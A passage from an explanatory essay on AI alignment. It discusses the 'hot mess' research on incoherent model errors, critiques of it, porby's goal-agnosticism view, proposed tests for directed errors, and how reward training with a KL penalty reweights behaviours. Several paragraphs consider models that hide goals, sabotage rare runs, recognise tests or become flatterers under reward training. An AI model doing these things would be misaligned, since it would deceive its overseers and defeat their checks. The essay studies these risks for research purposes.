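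Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy exam questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A critical web post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma 3 models' errors became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions.

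In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. According to the critical post, the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it provides almost no evidence about systems that can do a task but aim at something else.

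An exact posterior sampler would also have high error-incoherence whenever its posterior was uncertain. If it assigned 60% probability to the right answer on every question, it would behave exactly like the second model in the example. So high variance between runs is not evidence against the posterior-sampler idealization.

A high share of incoherent error is not evidence against a hidden goal. Suppose a model does a task properly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and sabotages it in the other to advance a fixed plan. Its squared bias is 0.000001 and its variance 0.000999, so 99.9% of its error counts as incoherent. The critical post raises a similar objection, that the paper more or less assumes away the possibility of deceptive models. In the comments, someone replying for the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers. The commenter explained that the researchers had studied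 only how consistent errors were across samples, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

Hägele and colleagues also argue that developers shouldn't expect a network to become a consistent optimizer without considerable effort, because consistent optimizers are a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems. The critical post's reply is that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training routinely produces them. AI companies are also putting considerable effort into systems that can work on difficult problems for long periods.

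### Can undirected errors be dangerous?

Averaging over repeated runs reduces a model's random errors but not its systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over as many as 32 runs, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is useful for exam questions, but an AI system that acts in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again, so its random errors remain.

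*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that how much a system influences its environment matters more than how coherent it is. It quotes a blog post by the researchers it criticizes, which imagines an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. A commenter on the *FAQ* worried that a powerful goal-agnostic system could cause vast, irreversible damage because it did not care enough to check the consequences of its actions. porby accepts this possibility but tends to class it as accidental misuse by people who failed to set the system up carefully.

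Others worry that the unexplained part of a model's error could hide a goal. The measured errors are large enough for that. If the gap on web text were 0.01 nats per token, similar to some of the excess losses on coin flips, the total divergence over a 1,000-token reply would be 10 nats. Almost all of the model's replies could then be ones the ideal predictor would never write. But getting the frequencies of ordinary words slightly wrong could also produce a 10-nat divergence, so the size of the gap doesn't make a hidden goal likely.

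A system whose errors have no consistent relationship to outcomes has no preferences about the world, however inaccurate it is. Showing that a model's errors are not directed at outcomes would therefore be enough to support goal agnosticism, even if the errors are not zero.

### Testing for direction

The *FAQ* asks whether a predictor makes predictions that improve its later predictions. One could test this by training small networks on two artificial datasets in which every sequence starts with A or B with equal probability. In the first, repetitive text that is easy to predict follows A, and random digits follow B. The second swaps them. An ideal predictor gives A a probability of 0.50 in both.

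Suppose the network trained on the first dataset gives the letter A a probability of 0.56 and the network trained on the second gives it 0.52. The average of 0.54 indicates a bias of 4 percentage points towards A, regardless of what follows. Half the difference indicates a bias of 2 points towards whichever letter makes later text easier to predict. A single pair of networks could differ by chance, so the tester would need to repeat the training many times.

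porby's argument about predictive loss implies no such lean after ordinary pretraining. The tester could also include networks rewarded for correct predictions over whole passages that they generate, to check that the test can detect steering when it occurs.

It is harder to test whether a model responds to outcomes in the world, because an ideal text predictor also responds to consequences when writers do. A threatened witness writes a different statement, and a model that predicts the statement well will reflect the threat. An error that pointed the same way across unrelated sources would be stronger evidence of a goal in the model itself. For example, no ordinary mix of writers would explain why a model's recipes, chess commentary and server logs all erred towards text that led people to give AI systems more computing power. porby expects different kinds of agent outside the training distribution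 to have no reason to share goals, unless a single deceptive system is behind them all.

The tester would have to choose the outcome in advance, because among 1,000 candidate outcomes, about 50 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if the errors had no direction. The test could also miss a goal that affected outputs only in rare contexts, or a system that recognized the test.

Studying a network's internal activity might help, because a goal-agnostic model would have no motive to disguise that activity. porby says that small experiments cannot prove that future models will be goal agnostic, but that evidence against goal agnosticism would be "a huge update".

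### What reward training changes

After reward training, the weights of the sources no longer depend only on their priors and the evidence in the context. At the optimum for a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β, training has multiplied the probability of each reply by exp(r / β) and rescaled. If the base model is a mixture of sources, the result is a mixture with new weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × the source's average value of exp(r / β)

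Suppose an honest adviser has a weight of 99% and a flatterer 1%, and each of the flatterer's replies gets a reward 1 higher than the adviser's. If β is 0.2, training multiplies the flatterer's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its weight to 60%, even though nothing in the context has made it more likely that a flatterer is writing. Korbak and colleagues can still call the result a posterior only because they count the reward as evidence.

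Some rewards make the new weights depend on consequences more than others do. A filter for swear words scores only the text. A rater's approval is a reaction to the text, so it is already one of the text's effects. When the reward is based on whether a customer buys something or a program runs successfully, the weights depend on what happens in the world. The premise that they ignore consequences is then false by construction, even if the base model was a perfect posterior sampler.

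The hot-mess results give little reason to worry less about badly chosen rewards. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between the training objective and what developers wanted. They worry that where there is a mismatch, it will make up most of the error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink.

### What carries over from the base model

At the optimum, two replies with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. The trained model can therefore retain the base model's knowledge of spelling, chemistry or how a physicist writes where the reward is the same across replies.

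Extremely low probabilities can also stay extremely low after training. With β at 0.05 and rewards that differ by at most 1, training can make a one-in-a-million action almost certain, as in the earlier example, but a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁷⁷ would stay below 10⁻⁶⁸. The rarity of dangerous behaviour in the base model is therefore a reliable protection only if that behaviour is far rarer than any sampling test could establish.

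This protection also depends on the penalty working as intended. Cohen and colleagues had trouble setting a fixed penalty per token. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning.

Limiting the average total divergence instead would give weaker protection against very rare behaviour. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent could, in about 6% of its conversations, produce a behaviour that the base model gives a probability of 10⁻⁷⁷. It would diverge by about 175 nats in those conversations and hardly at all in the others.

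porby suspects that fine-tuning can build the character of a helpful assistant into a model, so that its values no longer depend on a prompt that calls for such a character. In porby's view, this would probably change behaviour on unfamiliar inputs in ways that look more like noise than like a new goal. Jailbreaks and strange responses to rare tokens suggest that the assistant's values are still not fully unconditional.

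porby was writing about GPT-4 and Claude 2, before developers trained models with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The judgement may not hold for newer models, whose training puts more weight on the results of long sequences of steps. Testers could check by running the same tests for direction on a model before and after reward training. A lean towards some outcome that appeared only afterwards would have come from that training, and good predictions by the base model would be no evidence against it.
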